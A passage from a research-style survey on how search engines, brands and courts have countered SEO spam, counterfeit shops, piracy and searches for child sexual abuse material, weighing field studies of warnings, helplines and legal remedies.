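| Google stops telling websites which search words a visitor used | October 2011 to March 2012 | Up 9.9 points |
| Firefox, Safari and Chrome switch to encrypted search | July 2012 to January 2013 | Levels off, then falls about 20 points from its peak |

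Google's Panda ranking update of February 2011 was its main move against thin and copied content. It lowered the share of redirecting results for only about two months.

Hiding the search words looked more promising, because the planted code used them to pick out buyers. But Google had announced the change well in advance so that honest site owners could prepare, which gave spammers time to prepare too. One spammer's GR software, in a version dated October 28, 2011, redirected visitors arriving from any Google service, whatever they had searched for.

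The fall in 2013 is harder to explain. Leontiadis and colleagues thought encrypted search was a plausible cause because it broke the simplest redirects for most users, but they did not claim to have shown this. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies also became more common whenever redirects became rarer, so some of the spam had only changed form. The crawler may also have missed newer tricks. A malware-scanning service flagged about a fifth of the unclassified pages the researchers sent it. But even at its height, this hidden spam made up no more than 7 percent of all results, too little to explain a fall of 20 points.

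Google's next large ranking update, Penguin, arrived in April 2012 and demoted sites that relied on link schemes. Redirects to pharmacies kept growing until late that year, which suggests that Penguin did little against hacked sites. However, the researchers also improved their crawler that April to detect a newer kind of redirect, which may account for part of the later growth.

The median length of a hacked site's infection fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. An infection counted as over when the owner removed the code or the site disappeared from the search results. Spammers made up for the shorter infections by hacking more sites. The number of infected sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four in late 2012, then fell somewhat.

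If each hacked site works for half as long, a spammer must hack twice as many to keep the same number working. Faster cleanup therefore made spamming more work, but hacking neglected sites was so easy that spammers expanded anyway. They may also have changed targets. Cleanup of university sites went from much slower than average to average by mid-2011, and around then .org sites became the slow ones. The slowest owners barely improved, and 459 sites stayed infected for two years or more.

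The intermediate sites that collected visitors from many hacked pages and passed them to pharmacies got less attention. They lasted a median of 86 days, compared with 34 for hacked sites counted the same way. Yet only seven hosting networks supported more than ten of these intermediaries a day. When a US cloud provider apparently shut them out in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network. Leontiadis and colleagues recommended that hosting companies act together while search engines demote the poisoned results, a combination nobody had tried at the time.

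### A botnet of fewer than a thousand sites

The crawls of drug searches cover many spammers at once, but Wang and colleagues followed a single one. They contacted about 40 owners of hacked sites, and one sent them the planted code. From it they learned that every site in the GR network fetched its instructions from a central server, so they could download the instructions too. They watched the network for nine months from October 2011 and matched it with an earlier crawl of Google results from April to October of that year.

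The operator targeted topics that had suddenly become popular. He also concentrated his links on a few sites at a time. In the first weeks of monitoring, about a dozen sites each received hundreds of links a day from the rest of the network, while more than 500 received fewer than ten. This pushed a few pages to the top of the search results, where most people click, and kept the other sites in reserve. From time to time he switched the links to a new set of sites.

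He controlled fewer than a thousand sites, but on April 24, 2011, his pages made up 69 percent of all the cloaked results in the crawl. During that surge, the number of poisoned results for one set of searches rose from 374 to 1,089 in a day. Google needed more than 48 hours to start counteracting them, and a search topic that is popular for only a few days may have lost most of its value by then.

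Notifying site owners had little effect. The researchers wrote to nearly 70, and seven removed the code. Of the sites that somebody eventually cleaned or shut down, more than half had been infected for over two months. But a hacked site makes money only while it appears in search results and redirects visitors. Of the 2,128 sites that did so in the 2011 crawl, 56 percent did so for less than a week. Google's demotions and malware warnings must account for some of the gap between how long sites stayed infected and how long they redirected searchers, and the operator's own rotation of sites must account for some.

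The operator's most profitable product was fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying to remove viruses they do not have. In the summer of 2011, the FBI led a crackdown on that business. From July to October, almost none of GR's results redirected anyone. The operator tried pirated software, malware downloads and selling clicks to an advertising broker, but never returned to his earlier level of activity.

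Wang and colleagues concluded that cutting off revenue worked better than cleaning up sites. Their evidence comes from one botnet and one event, and Google's warnings had already cut the number of active results between late April and the end of June. The better argument for their conclusion is that after the crackdown, the operator had lost his best customer but kept nearly all of his equipment, including hundreds of hacked sites.

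### Labels and demotion in the counterfeit trade

*Search + Seizure* (2014) is the most thorough test of defenses against SEO spam in this period. From November 13, 2013 to July 15, 2014, Wang and colleagues ran 100 searches a day for each of 16 brands or types of product, such as Louis Vuitton and watches, and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, counting a result again on each day it appeared. If the crawl ran every day, that is about 7 percent of the results it collected. For the five worst-hit brands, the share of poisoned results in the top 100 peaked at 31 to 42 percent.

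The poisoned results used 27,008 doorways and led to 7,484 shops. To find out who was behind them, the researchers sorted 491 pages by hand and trained software to recognize each group's habits in the code of its pages. On pages it had not seen, the software identified the right group 87 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The researchers attributed 58 percent of the poisoned results, but only 11 percent of the shops, to 52 campaigns.

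They also estimated sales. The shops numbered their orders consecutively, so a researcher could start an order, stop before paying, and do the same a week later. The difference between the two order numbers showed how many orders customers had started in between. Since some customers also stop before paying, the method gives an upper limit on sales. The researchers did this 1,408 times at 290 shops.

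Google labeled 2.5 percent of the poisoned results "This site may be hacked". Where the researchers could time the label, it appeared on average 13 to 32 days after the doorway became active. The range is wide because a doorway might be missing from the crawl for days before it reappeared with a label.

Google put the label only on a site's home page, although the spammers' pages were usually deeper in the site. Labeling every result from the sites Google already knew about would have raised the number of labeled results from 68,193 to 102,104, only about 3.7 percent of the total, because most doorways were on sites that Google had not labeled at all. Users could also click through the label, whereas Google put a full warning page in front of sites that spread malware.

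Demotion may have done more, and the best evidence is the collapse of a campaign called KEY, which had 1,980 doorways and sold 28 brands. In mid-December 2013 most of its results fell out of the top 100, and Google labeled half of the rest. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and its shops then stopped processing payments. Wang and colleagues believed that Google's pressure had an effect, but they did not know whether the results fell because Google demoted the doorways or because the campaign stopped promoting them.

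A second campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top 10 for most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Pushing spam off the first page was apparently not enough to reduce its orders. When one campaign disappeared, others took its place in the results, so a demotion that ruined one spammer did not necessarily reduce the spam that shoppers saw.

### What a seized domain cost each side

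Brand owners cannot change search rankings, but they can ask a court to hand over a shop's web address. Two firms did most of this work for the brands in the study:

| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Domains in court papers, 2012 to mid-2014 | 31,819 | 8,056 |
| Seized shops that the crawl saw | 214 | 76 |
| Average life before seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
| Shops whose doorways then led to a new shop | 130 | 57 |
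| Average time until they did | 7 days | 15 days |
| New shops that the firm also seized | 59 | 22 |

The crawl found 7,484 shops, and only 290 of them (3.9 percent) were seized, even though seizures overall covered nearly 40,000 domains. Almost two thirds of the seized shops had a known successor. When a brand seized a British Abercrombie shop on February 9, 2014, the campaign behind it pointed its doorways to a new address within 24 hours. Orders at the old shop dropped at once, while the campaign's other shops continued as before.

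The owners of one shop selling counterfeit Chanel goods had left its visitor statistics public, as had the owners of many phishing sites in Moore and Clayton's study. The shop received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014. Wang and colleagues estimated one sale for every 151 visits, which would make about 620 orders, or ten a day.

They also give the example of a counterfeit handbag that may sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. At that margin, 620 orders would yield a profit of about $143,000 in two months, or $2,300 a day. The true profit must have been lower, because the order count is an upper limit and the calculation leaves out shipping, payment fees and the cost of the SEO.

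A new domain costs a few dollars, and the legal process to seize one can cost 50 to 100 times as much. For a $10 domain, the brand spends $500 to $1,000, while the shop recovers its $10 with the first handbag it sells. The shop loses more from the orders it misses before its doorways lead to a new address. On the figures above, a gap of seven days would cost it at most $16,000, and a gap of one day about $2,300. The Chanel shop had no such gap, because its doorways had switched to a second domain at the end of June, before the brand seized the first on July 11.

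Brands could narrow the difference by filing against hundreds or thousands of domains in one case. But they usually waited months between cases, so a shop had about two months to sell before it lost its domain.

### What spammers found hard to replace

How much a defense hurt spammers depended mainly on how hard it was to replace what it took away. Domains were nearly free, so counterfeiters moved their shops to new ones after seizures, which cost the brands more than the counterfeiters. Hiding the search words removed one way of spotting buyers, but spammers had another within weeks. Hacked sites took some work to replace, so faster cleanup made spamming harder, though not enough to reduce the amount of spam. GR's operator found that a profitable product was much harder to replace.

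Payment may be a similar weak point. When Wang and colleagues bought goods from 16 counterfeit shops, all the payments went through three banks, two in China and one in Korea. They suggested putting pressure on the banks as a next step but did not test it. Customs officials also seize some of the goods. One supplier's tracking pages listed about 279,000 parcels over nine months, of which officials seized roughly 19,000, or 7 percent. Most of the others arrived, so the supplier could treat the loss as a cost of business.

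### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

Much of the later spam involves no hacking. A website that recommends headphones can add affiliate links, which earn it a commission when a reader buys. Many honest reviewers do this, but so do sites that publish long lists of products nobody has tested.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" about every two weeks from August 2022 to September 2023. They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a private search site that shows Google's results. For comparison, they also used a simple research search engine and the large collection of web pages it searches.

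Pages with affiliate links made up 29 percent of results on Startpage, 42 percent on Bing, 41 percent on DuckDuckGo and 18 percent on the research engine, compared with 2.35 percent of pages in the whole collection. Some of this gap is natural, since people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often carry such links. But higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. These are averages over millions of results and cannot predict where any single page will rank.

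Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Several spam sites vanished after an update, and pages full of affiliate links became rarer on Startpage, but they gradually returned between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effects noticeable but mostly short-lived. Twelve years earlier, Google's Panda update had similarly reduced spam in drug searches for two months. The largest single improvement was on Bing, where the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down on spam or had benefited from Google's updates.

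The study covers one kind of search, in English, for about a year, and it measures quality by features such as vocabulary and links instead of by asking users. By these measures, Google's results had slightly less affiliate spam and somewhat poorer text at the end than at the start. These findings do not answer the question in the paper's title, whether Google as a whole had become worse, and because the crawl began in 2022, they provide no comparison with 2012.

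Some of the spam sites had started as ordinary websites that someone had probably bought or hijacked for their reputation. Others were sections of respectable magazines, which had found that cheap product reviews ranked well under their name. Existing rules against hacking and bought links did not fit either case well.

### The 2024 policies and enforcement since

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced rules against three practices that the company had seen growing: reviving expired domains, producing content in bulk and abusing a site's reputation. The rule on bulk content applies "no matter how it's created", so Google only has to prove that the pages exist mainly to manipulate rankings. It does not have to prove that a machine wrote them, which would become harder every year as language models improve.

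The site reputation rule covers websites that rent out their good reputation. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* gives the example of an outside company publishing payday loan reviews on a trusted educational website. Google gave site owners two months' notice and began enforcing the rule on May 5, 2024.

Publishers could respond by moving the pages, and Google tries to anticipate this in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024). Content moved to another established site may still break the rule. Content moved to a new domain is far less likely to, because the domain has no reputation to exploit. Google in effect allows spammers to move to places where their content has to rank by itself. Spammers who do so lose the benefit of the host site's reputation, so this is one of the few rules under which moving is a serious setback.

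However, enforcement depends on human reviewers at Google, who weigh the design, quality and authorship of the pages, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. In Google's examples, a coupon section that a newspaper edits with a partner is probably acceptable, and an unsigned article on CBD oil copied from an online marketplace is probably not. Such judgments are slow and open to dispute, and site owners can appeal them. According to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026), Google stopped applying these manual demotions to users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein on August 30, 2026, to settle an EU case.

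Automated enforcement comes in spam updates, which change the detection systems for all sites and languages. The August 2025 update took nearly 27 days to roll out, and Search Engine Roundtable (2025) noted that an affected site can take many months to recover. That delay does much more harm to a business that depends on search traffic than to a spammer who can register another domain.

In 2026 the updates came more often. Google's status page lists spam updates in March, June and August, which took between 19.5 hours and just under three days. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* that a fourth began in September and ended on October 8, after 13 days and 16 hours. These durations show how long Google took to apply each update, not how much spam it removed or how much came back.

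*The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares Google's broader ranking update of November 2026 to Panda and advises site owners to look for losses in folders and subdomains built from templates. In the drug searches of 2011, the gains from the original Panda disappeared within about three months, so a crawl in the spring of 2027 would be a reasonable test of whether the new update's gains last longer.

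## Field studies of warnings and blocked searches

Search engines mostly fought dork queries by limiting how fast a program could search, and SEO spam by changing which pages ranked. They respond more directly to searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), by filtering the results and showing the searcher a warning. Researchers have measured the effect with public search statistics, company logs and randomized experiments, making this the best-documented case of a search engine intervening based on what a person searches for. But almost none of these studies track people who move to another site.

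### The changes of 2013

In a speech on July 22, 2013, *The internet and pornography*, British prime minister David Cameron demanded that search companies return no results for a list of terms supplied by the police and warn anyone who used them. He complained that the companies removed illegal images only after somebody had reported them. The companies compared themselves to a post office, which nobody blames for what is in a sealed package. Cameron replied that a search engine also helps people find the package. He called for a progress report in October and said the government was already looking at legislation in case progress was slow.

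After the speech, a police unit gave the companies a list of terms that it considered unambiguous, according to the UK government. The government's *Internet safety summit at Downing Street* lists the changes that the companies announced at the meeting on November 18. Google had cleaned up the results for 100,000 searches and showed warnings on 13,000. It planned to extend the filtering to 159 languages within six months. Microsoft had blocked results for the police list on Bing and on the Yahoo searches that Bing supplied. Both companies had also stopped suggesting such searches in their search boxes. The warnings described the consequences of looking for CSAM and pointed to charities such as Stop It Now, which runs an anonymous helpline for people worried about their own behavior.

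Experts quoted in Channel 4's *Google and Bing pledge to block online child abuse images* (2013) expected the blocking to have minimal effect. John Carr, who represented a coalition of children's charities, was more positive in a statement published by Microsoft (2013), but said the next challenge was working out how to measure the effect.

### A 67 percent fall in searches

*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) was the first serious attempt using public data. Steel used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is relative to other times and places, and a similar tool from Yandex, the largest search engine in Russia. Steel entered terms from an earlier study into both tools, collected the related searches they suggested, and repeated the process. The final list had 72 English terms, and for each, at least three quarters of the related searches were clearly for CSAM. A list of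 100 searches for adult pornography served as a comparison.

On Google, searches for the 72 terms began to drop steeply in July 2013 and fell by 67 percent within about a year. Searches for adult pornography held steady, so a general decline in searching for sexual material cannot explain the fall. On Yandex, which had not adopted similar measures, searches for CSAM neither fell nor rose, so the people who stopped searching for it on Google had apparently not moved to Yandex. Americans were heavily overrepresented among those searching Yandex for CSAM, but they seem to have discovered Yandex before 2013.

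The fall started four months before Google and Microsoft announced their changes, so it is hard to attribute to those changes alone. Some measures came earlier. Cameron said in July that the companies were already working on a campaign to deter searchers, and Microsoft said it had been strengthening its processes "since the summer". According to ITPro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse*, Bing began showing warnings in Britain in July. But Steel's 67 percent is for Google, and warnings on Bing in one country cannot have caused most of it. Google may have filtered results before it said so, or the worldwide news coverage may have frightened people. Steel did not attribute the fall to any single event. The 67 percent therefore probably includes the effects of publicity and fear as well as those of the filters and warnings.

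Google Trends also cannot show how many people stopped. Searchers change their vocabulary, and about a fifth of the most popular terms in 2014 differed from those of 2009. Anyone who switched to a word outside the list of 72 would look like someone who had stopped. Steel acknowledged that others may have moved to peer-to-peer file sharing or to Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. By the displacement formula given earlier, the total would have fallen by only about a third if half of the missing searches had moved elsewhere.

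### Experiments with decoy websites

To find out what a warning does by itself, researchers have to randomly choose who sees it. Doing this with real CSAM would be illegal, so the criminologist Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues used legal stand-ins. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) used a fake website that claimed to offer pornography with performers who had only just reached adulthood. Some visitors could go straight to the site, others saw a warning first, and the team counted how many tried to enter. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with young men and added messages offering help. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, the fake website offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman,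 and the warning said that sharing images of people who looked under 18 was illegal.

| Decoy site | Participants | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal pornography, 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Legal pornography, 2024 | 474 men aged 18–30 | about 75% | 35–47% |
| Pornography in return for an image | 528 men aged 18–32 | 60% | 38–43% |

Some people turned back without any warning, so the fair measure is the share of people who would otherwise have continued but whom the warning stopped. In 2021 the warnings stopped between 15 and 34 percent of these people, depending on the message, and in 2024 between 37 and 53 percent. The most effective messages in 2021 told people that the police could trace their internet address or that the material might be illegal. In 2024 an offer of help worked nearly as well as a threat, and adding a picture did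 not make the warnings more effective.

These are the only experiments on the subject that randomly assigned people to see a warning or no warning, so they are the best evidence that warnings have an effect. But each group had only about 65 to 180 people, and the material was legal. The researchers also observed only one decision per person, so they would have missed a man who turned back and found another site a minute later.

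### The reThink trial on Pornhub

Since February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub has shown warnings to British users who search for CSAM. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten answers that told people about Stop It Now. Two child protection charities were behind the project. The Internet Watch Foundation built the chatbot, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs Stop It Now. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the results up to August 2023.

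The Internet Watch Foundation counted about 2.8 million displays of the chatbot on Pornhub, while Pornhub's own count was closer to 2.2 million. The evaluation had detailed records for one year, in which about 2.2 million browsing sessions triggered a warning. Almost 82 percent of those sessions triggered only one warning. In its summary, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation took this to mean that one message was enough to stop the illegal searches in those sessions.

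The data can't confirm that reading. Without a group that saw no warning, nobody can know how many people would have made only one such search anyway. The average session with one warning contained about 25 searches, so many of these people were mostly looking for something else, and some of the terms that triggered the warning were ambiguous. The data also counted sessions rather than people. Pornhub recognized returning visitors by a cookie, so anyone who opened a private window or switched devices started a new session with no earlier warnings on record.

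Other parts of the evaluation suggest that the chatbot had a real but modest effect. The share of Pornhub searches in Britain that triggered a warning was about 0.101 percent in July 2021, before the chatbot, and 0.080 percent in July 2022, with the chatbot running. It was 0.088 percent in July 2023, when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks. A rise after removal is better evidence than a fall alone, because a steady downward trend cannot produce a rise. However, Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before, and the 2023 figure covers only a few weeks. The evaluation also had no data from before the warnings began, so it could not measure the effect of the warning itself.

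Few people sought help. Of the roughly 2.8 million displays, 1,656 led to a request for more information and 490 to a visit to the Stop It Now website, or about one visit per 5,700 displays. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the project had probably prompted. Some callers were distressed and wanted help, others were afraid they were now on a police list, and some wanted staff to remove the warning so they could carry on. The chatbot was busiest around 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed.

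Interest also faded, most sharply after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that many of the later "new" sessions came from people who had already seen the same message and learned to ignore it, and they recommend changing the message regularly. They also reviewed 132 chatbot conversations. About half of the typed ones went badly, often because an angry user insisted that he had done nothing wrong and the chatbot had no suitable answer.

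### Google's logs from 2025

Google has much better data than any outside researcher, and it published some in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). The lead authors work at Google, and most of the others are academics or work for organizations that offer treatment and helplines. Google cannot release the logs, so outsiders cannot check the analysis.

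By 2025 Google was showing a warning above the results of searches that appeared to seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The warning appeared in 21 countries and regions on about 20 million searches a month, including false positives such as searches by people following a news story. It mainly told people how to report illegal material. On February 12, 2025, Google replaced it in eleven places with a message that stressed the consequences of looking for CSAM. In most of those places, the new message also linked to a local service offering confidential help. The researchers' main analysis covered nine countries, including the United States, Germany, France and Australia. They left out Britain, whose old message already had a help button, and South Korea, where Google had found no suitable service.

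They then asked how often a person who had made one search for CSAM made another in the same session. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a news story or a change in the search engine might alter the figure at the same time. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places that did not get the new message:

effect = (change in countries with the new message) − (change in comparison countries)

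In an invented example, repeat searches fall from 50 to 44 percent of sessions in the first group and from 40 to 38 percent in the second. The method would subtract the second group's two-point fall from the first group's six-point fall and attribute the remaining four points to the new message. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same number of percentage points without the new message.

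The comparison group was Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but showed no warning before or after the change. The main analysis used 696,653 sessions from the nine countries and 371,673 from the comparison group, covering about three weeks before the change and fourteen weeks after it. The share of sessions containing another such search fell by 3.8 percentage points more than it would have without the new message (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The effect became clear about two weeks after the change and settled after seven weeks.

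In the weeks before the change, the researchers found no sign that the two groups were on different paths, but three weeks is a short time in which to look. They also ran two further checks:

- Using only the European countries in both groups, the estimated fall was larger, at 5.6 points.
- Using people in the same countries who searched in a language that kept the old arrangement, such as Spanish speakers in the United States, the method failed. The two groups were already moving differently before the change, so the researchers could not calculate an effect.

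The failed check was the only one that would have compared people living under the same laws and reading much of the same news. Its failure does not show that the main result is wrong, but it leaves the result dependent on how well five mostly small European countries stand in for the others. This weakness showed in March 2025, when the arrest of a former politician in Denmark and a police operation in Austria set off a wave of searches by curious people. The difference between the groups shrank for a week or two, and the researchers had to explain the change by pointing to the news.

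The estimate compares a new message with an old one, not with no message. The comparison countries had no message, but the method uses only the changes within each country, not the differences in level between countries. Google had been showing some kind of warning since 2013, so the people most easily deterred may have stopped long before the study began. This is one reason 3.8 points looks small next to the results from the decoy websites.

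The result also covers only a single session, which could last from a few minutes to a day, so it doesn't show whether a person resumed the next morning. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who gave up looks the same in the logs as someone who left Google for a Tor browser.

Users clicked a button for one of the help services in 0.73 percent of the sessions in the nine countries, or about 5,000 sessions. In Britain the share rose from 0.5 percent in the month before the change to 1.7 percent in the month after, although Britain had no comparison group. Five of the services shared their visitor numbers, which all rose as soon as the new message appeared. The increase ranged from about one extra visitor a day in Ireland to 33 in Britain and 58 in Germany. The German figure is very uncertain, partly because advertising campaigns may have been running at the same time. These numbers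 exclude people who saw the message and telephoned later.

### Casual and determined searchers

People who go to the trouble of using Tor to search for CSAM are probably more committed, on average, than those who search on Google or Pornhub, where they are unlikely to find much of it. Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network, blocks these searches and shows a page about getting help instead. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine versions of that page that Ahmia tested in 2025. Over 140 days Ahmia showed 3.1 million warnings, on nearly 16 percent of all its searches. Some of these were false positives, because its list of banned terms includes ordinary sexual words.

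For the first 70 days Ahmia kept its old page, and 8.7 percent of warnings led to a click on a help link. During the 70-day test of a new page, 15.7 percent did. On seven of those days Ahmia chose the message at random for each search, and all eight persuasive messages drew more clicks than a neutral one. The most effective said that viewing such images adds to the harm done to children. But even the neutral message led to a click 12.2 percent of the time on those days, so a good part of the improvement probably came from the new page's simpler layout.

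The share of searches that triggered a warning hardly changed with the new warnings, though the data are also compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds. Ahmia does not track its users, so nobody could check whether the people who clicked came back. The high click rate should also be interpreted cautiously, because a blocked search on Ahmia leaves the user with little else to click, whereas Google shows its message above a page of other results.

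The longer-term record is more encouraging. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 58 percent drop in CSAM searches on Ahmia between 2017 and 2024, while its total traffic doubled. But Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* that CSAM was easy to reach through 21 of the 26 most-used Tor search engines. Ahmia's logs cannot show how much of the drop came from users moving to those engines.

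The evidence from searchers is mixed. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports the Finnish organization's survey of more than 6,000 people who searched for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17 percent said they had clicked for help or information, and three quarters said they had reflected on their behavior or changed it. These answers are self-reported, and most of the respondents had presumably gone on searching. The people interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had been arrested, and most had never come across an online warning. Those who had seen one closed the page or ignored it. But anyone whom a warning had stopped early would be much less likely to be arrested and interviewed, so the interviews provide almost no evidence of warnings' successes.

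The Pornhub data show a similar split. In sessions with up to seven warnings, people made slightly fewer flagged searches towards the end than at the beginning, but in sessions with eight or more they did not. Scanlan and colleagues identified 5,637 sessions, out of more than two million, in which the warnings seemed to make no difference. Together, the studies suggest that warnings turn away a fair number of people with a weak or passing interest but have little effect on determined searchers. Turning away the first group could still matter a great deal for prevention, since determined searchers may have started out merely curious. But a fall in searches will overstate the fall in harm if the people who remain are those who view the most.

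### Warnings and helplines on model services

A person can also ask a model to produce sexual images or stories about children. Developers have begun to copy the search engines' response. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the image-model developer Stability AI commits to showing a prevention message to users who ask for CSAM. Thorn (2026), a child-safety organization, recommends that cloud-based AI services check prompts for such requests and that developers display a warning when a prompt looks suspicious. No developer appears to have published a field study of its warnings comparable to Google's, so it is unknown whether they deter anyone.

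The search record gives some reason to expect that warnings on AI models would deter casual users. Unlike a search page, a model service can also respond to what the person says next. The Pornhub chatbot's prewritten answers failed in about half of the typed conversations, and a modern model should handle an angry or frightened user better. But someone who runs an open-weight image model at home sees a warning only if the software includes one, and can remove it. That person is in much the same position as a searcher who leaves Google for Tor.

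There is more evidence on prompts about suicide and self-harm, to which chatbots commonly respond by recommending a helpline. These prompts are only loosely comparable to those seeking CSAM, because the person at risk is the user and the aim is to direct them to help. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) gives an estimate, based on OpenAI figures, that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes new research in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but frequently did not refer the user to any source of help.

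A referral may also fail after the chatbot makes it. One participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI in a crisis, complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person went to sleep without calling, as did 16 percent of all respondents. The study counts this as a less desirable result than getting help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Many respondents were willing to accept help but distrusted the available human services. For them a helpline number may be the least useful answer, and repeating it may have the same effect as showing Pornhub users an unchanged warning for months.

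A chatbot can recommend outside help more than once in a conversation, and researchers have started to study how it uses these chances. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) mainly measures how many times a user can refuse, up to ten, before the chatbot stops recommending outside help. It also records two things that click counts on a search page cannot capture: whether the chatbot asked what was keeping the user from seeking help, and whether it presented itself as the user's source of support.

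In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects a ChatGPT user in crisis with someone the user already knows. This avoids people's distrust of helplines, but NPR found that a person in crisis might have trouble setting it up.

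## Court cases, settlements and removal laws

Search companies adopted most of the defenses described so far voluntarily. Courts and legislatures can require them to adopt defenses, and can also punish abusers or middlemen who sell access to the service. A company's signed admission is good evidence of what it did, while a plaintiff's allegations alone are weaker evidence. Legal records seldom show how much abuse took place before and after a case, because prosecutors and plaintiffs rarely have to measure it.

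### Google's pharmacy advertisements

The pharmacy case grew out of an unrelated fraud investigation. The main suspect fled to Mexico and advertised illegal drug sales through AdWords, Google's advertising program. After his capture he told investigators how he had done it, and they set up undercover websites to place similar ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google had known since 2003 that pharmacies generally could not legally ship prescription drugs from Canada to American customers. It blocked pharmacies in countries other than Canada from advertising to Americans but kept accepting ads from Canadian ones. Until 2009 its staff helped some of the Canadian pharmacies improve their ads and websites.

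In August 2011 Google accepted responsibility and forfeited $500 million. The sum covered both its revenue from the ads and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so Google paid more than it had earned from the ads.

Two years earlier, when it learned of the investigation, Google had begun to require certification from a program that did not accept Canadian pharmacies, and had hired an outside company to look for advertisers who got past this requirement. *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011) reported that Google told the news agency AFP it was "obvious with hindsight" that it should not have allowed the ads.

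The effect on illegal drug sales is much less clear. When Leontiadis and colleagues began their crawls in 2010, after the advertising change, hacked websites already supplied about a third of the results for drug searches. Unlicensed sellers could evidently reach customers without ads, but no comparable crawl from before 2009 shows whether they had moved from ads to SEO spam or had used both all along.

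### Copyright notices and demotion

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects a US search engine from liability for linking to a pirated copy if it removes the link promptly after the copyright owner complains. Copyright owners soon automated their complaints, and by the end of 2024 they had asked Google to remove more than 10 billion web addresses.

That total is a poor measure of how much pirated material disappeared from search results. In 2017 Google told the US Copyright Office that 99.95 percent of the addresses it had processed that January from its bulk-reporting program were not in its index, so they could not have appeared in results anyway.

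A pirate site can also publish the same film at a new address after Google delists the old one. So in August 2012 Google began to demote whole sites that had attracted many valid notices, and it strengthened the demotion in October 2014. In the 2016 edition of *How Google Fights Piracy*, Google reported that demoted sites lost an average of 89 percent of their visits from Google Search. But in an earlier edition it said that the major search engines together supplied less than 16 percent of visits to sites like The Pirate Bay. If both figures held for one site, demotion would have reduced its total visits by at most about 14 percent. Both figures come from Google, which had reason to play down the role of search in piracy.

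Demotion probably matters most for people who have no favorite pirate site yet. *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (Sivan, Smith and Telang, 2014) describes an experiment that randomly varied how prominently a search engine displayed legal and pirated sources of films. People were more likely to use legal sources when these were displayed more prominently, even if their first search suggested that they wanted a pirated copy. The researchers' center received film-industry funding. The experiment did not follow people's viewing over months, so it can't show how many later went back to piracy.

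Delisting on request also produces false positives. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample of automated requests, most of them to Google, and found that nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. In about 4 percent, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work.

Some false notices were deliberate. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* announced a suit against people who had submitted thousands of fraudulent copyright notices to harm competing businesses. Removing a rival from the results has much the same effect as raising one's own rank, so a law meant to reduce abuse gave spammers another way to manipulate search results.

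### Removing personal results in Europe

On May 13, 2014, the EU's highest court gave individuals a similar power over searches for their own names. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had complained that a search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The court ruled that a search engine must remove links from the results for a person's name if the information they lead to is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it. The newspaper could leave the notices online.

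Google has had to judge these requests ever since. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), written largely by Google employees, covers 3.2 million web addresses that people asked the company to delist. Google delisted a little under half of them. A group of 1,000 requesters, including law firms and reputation managers, made 16 percent of the requests.

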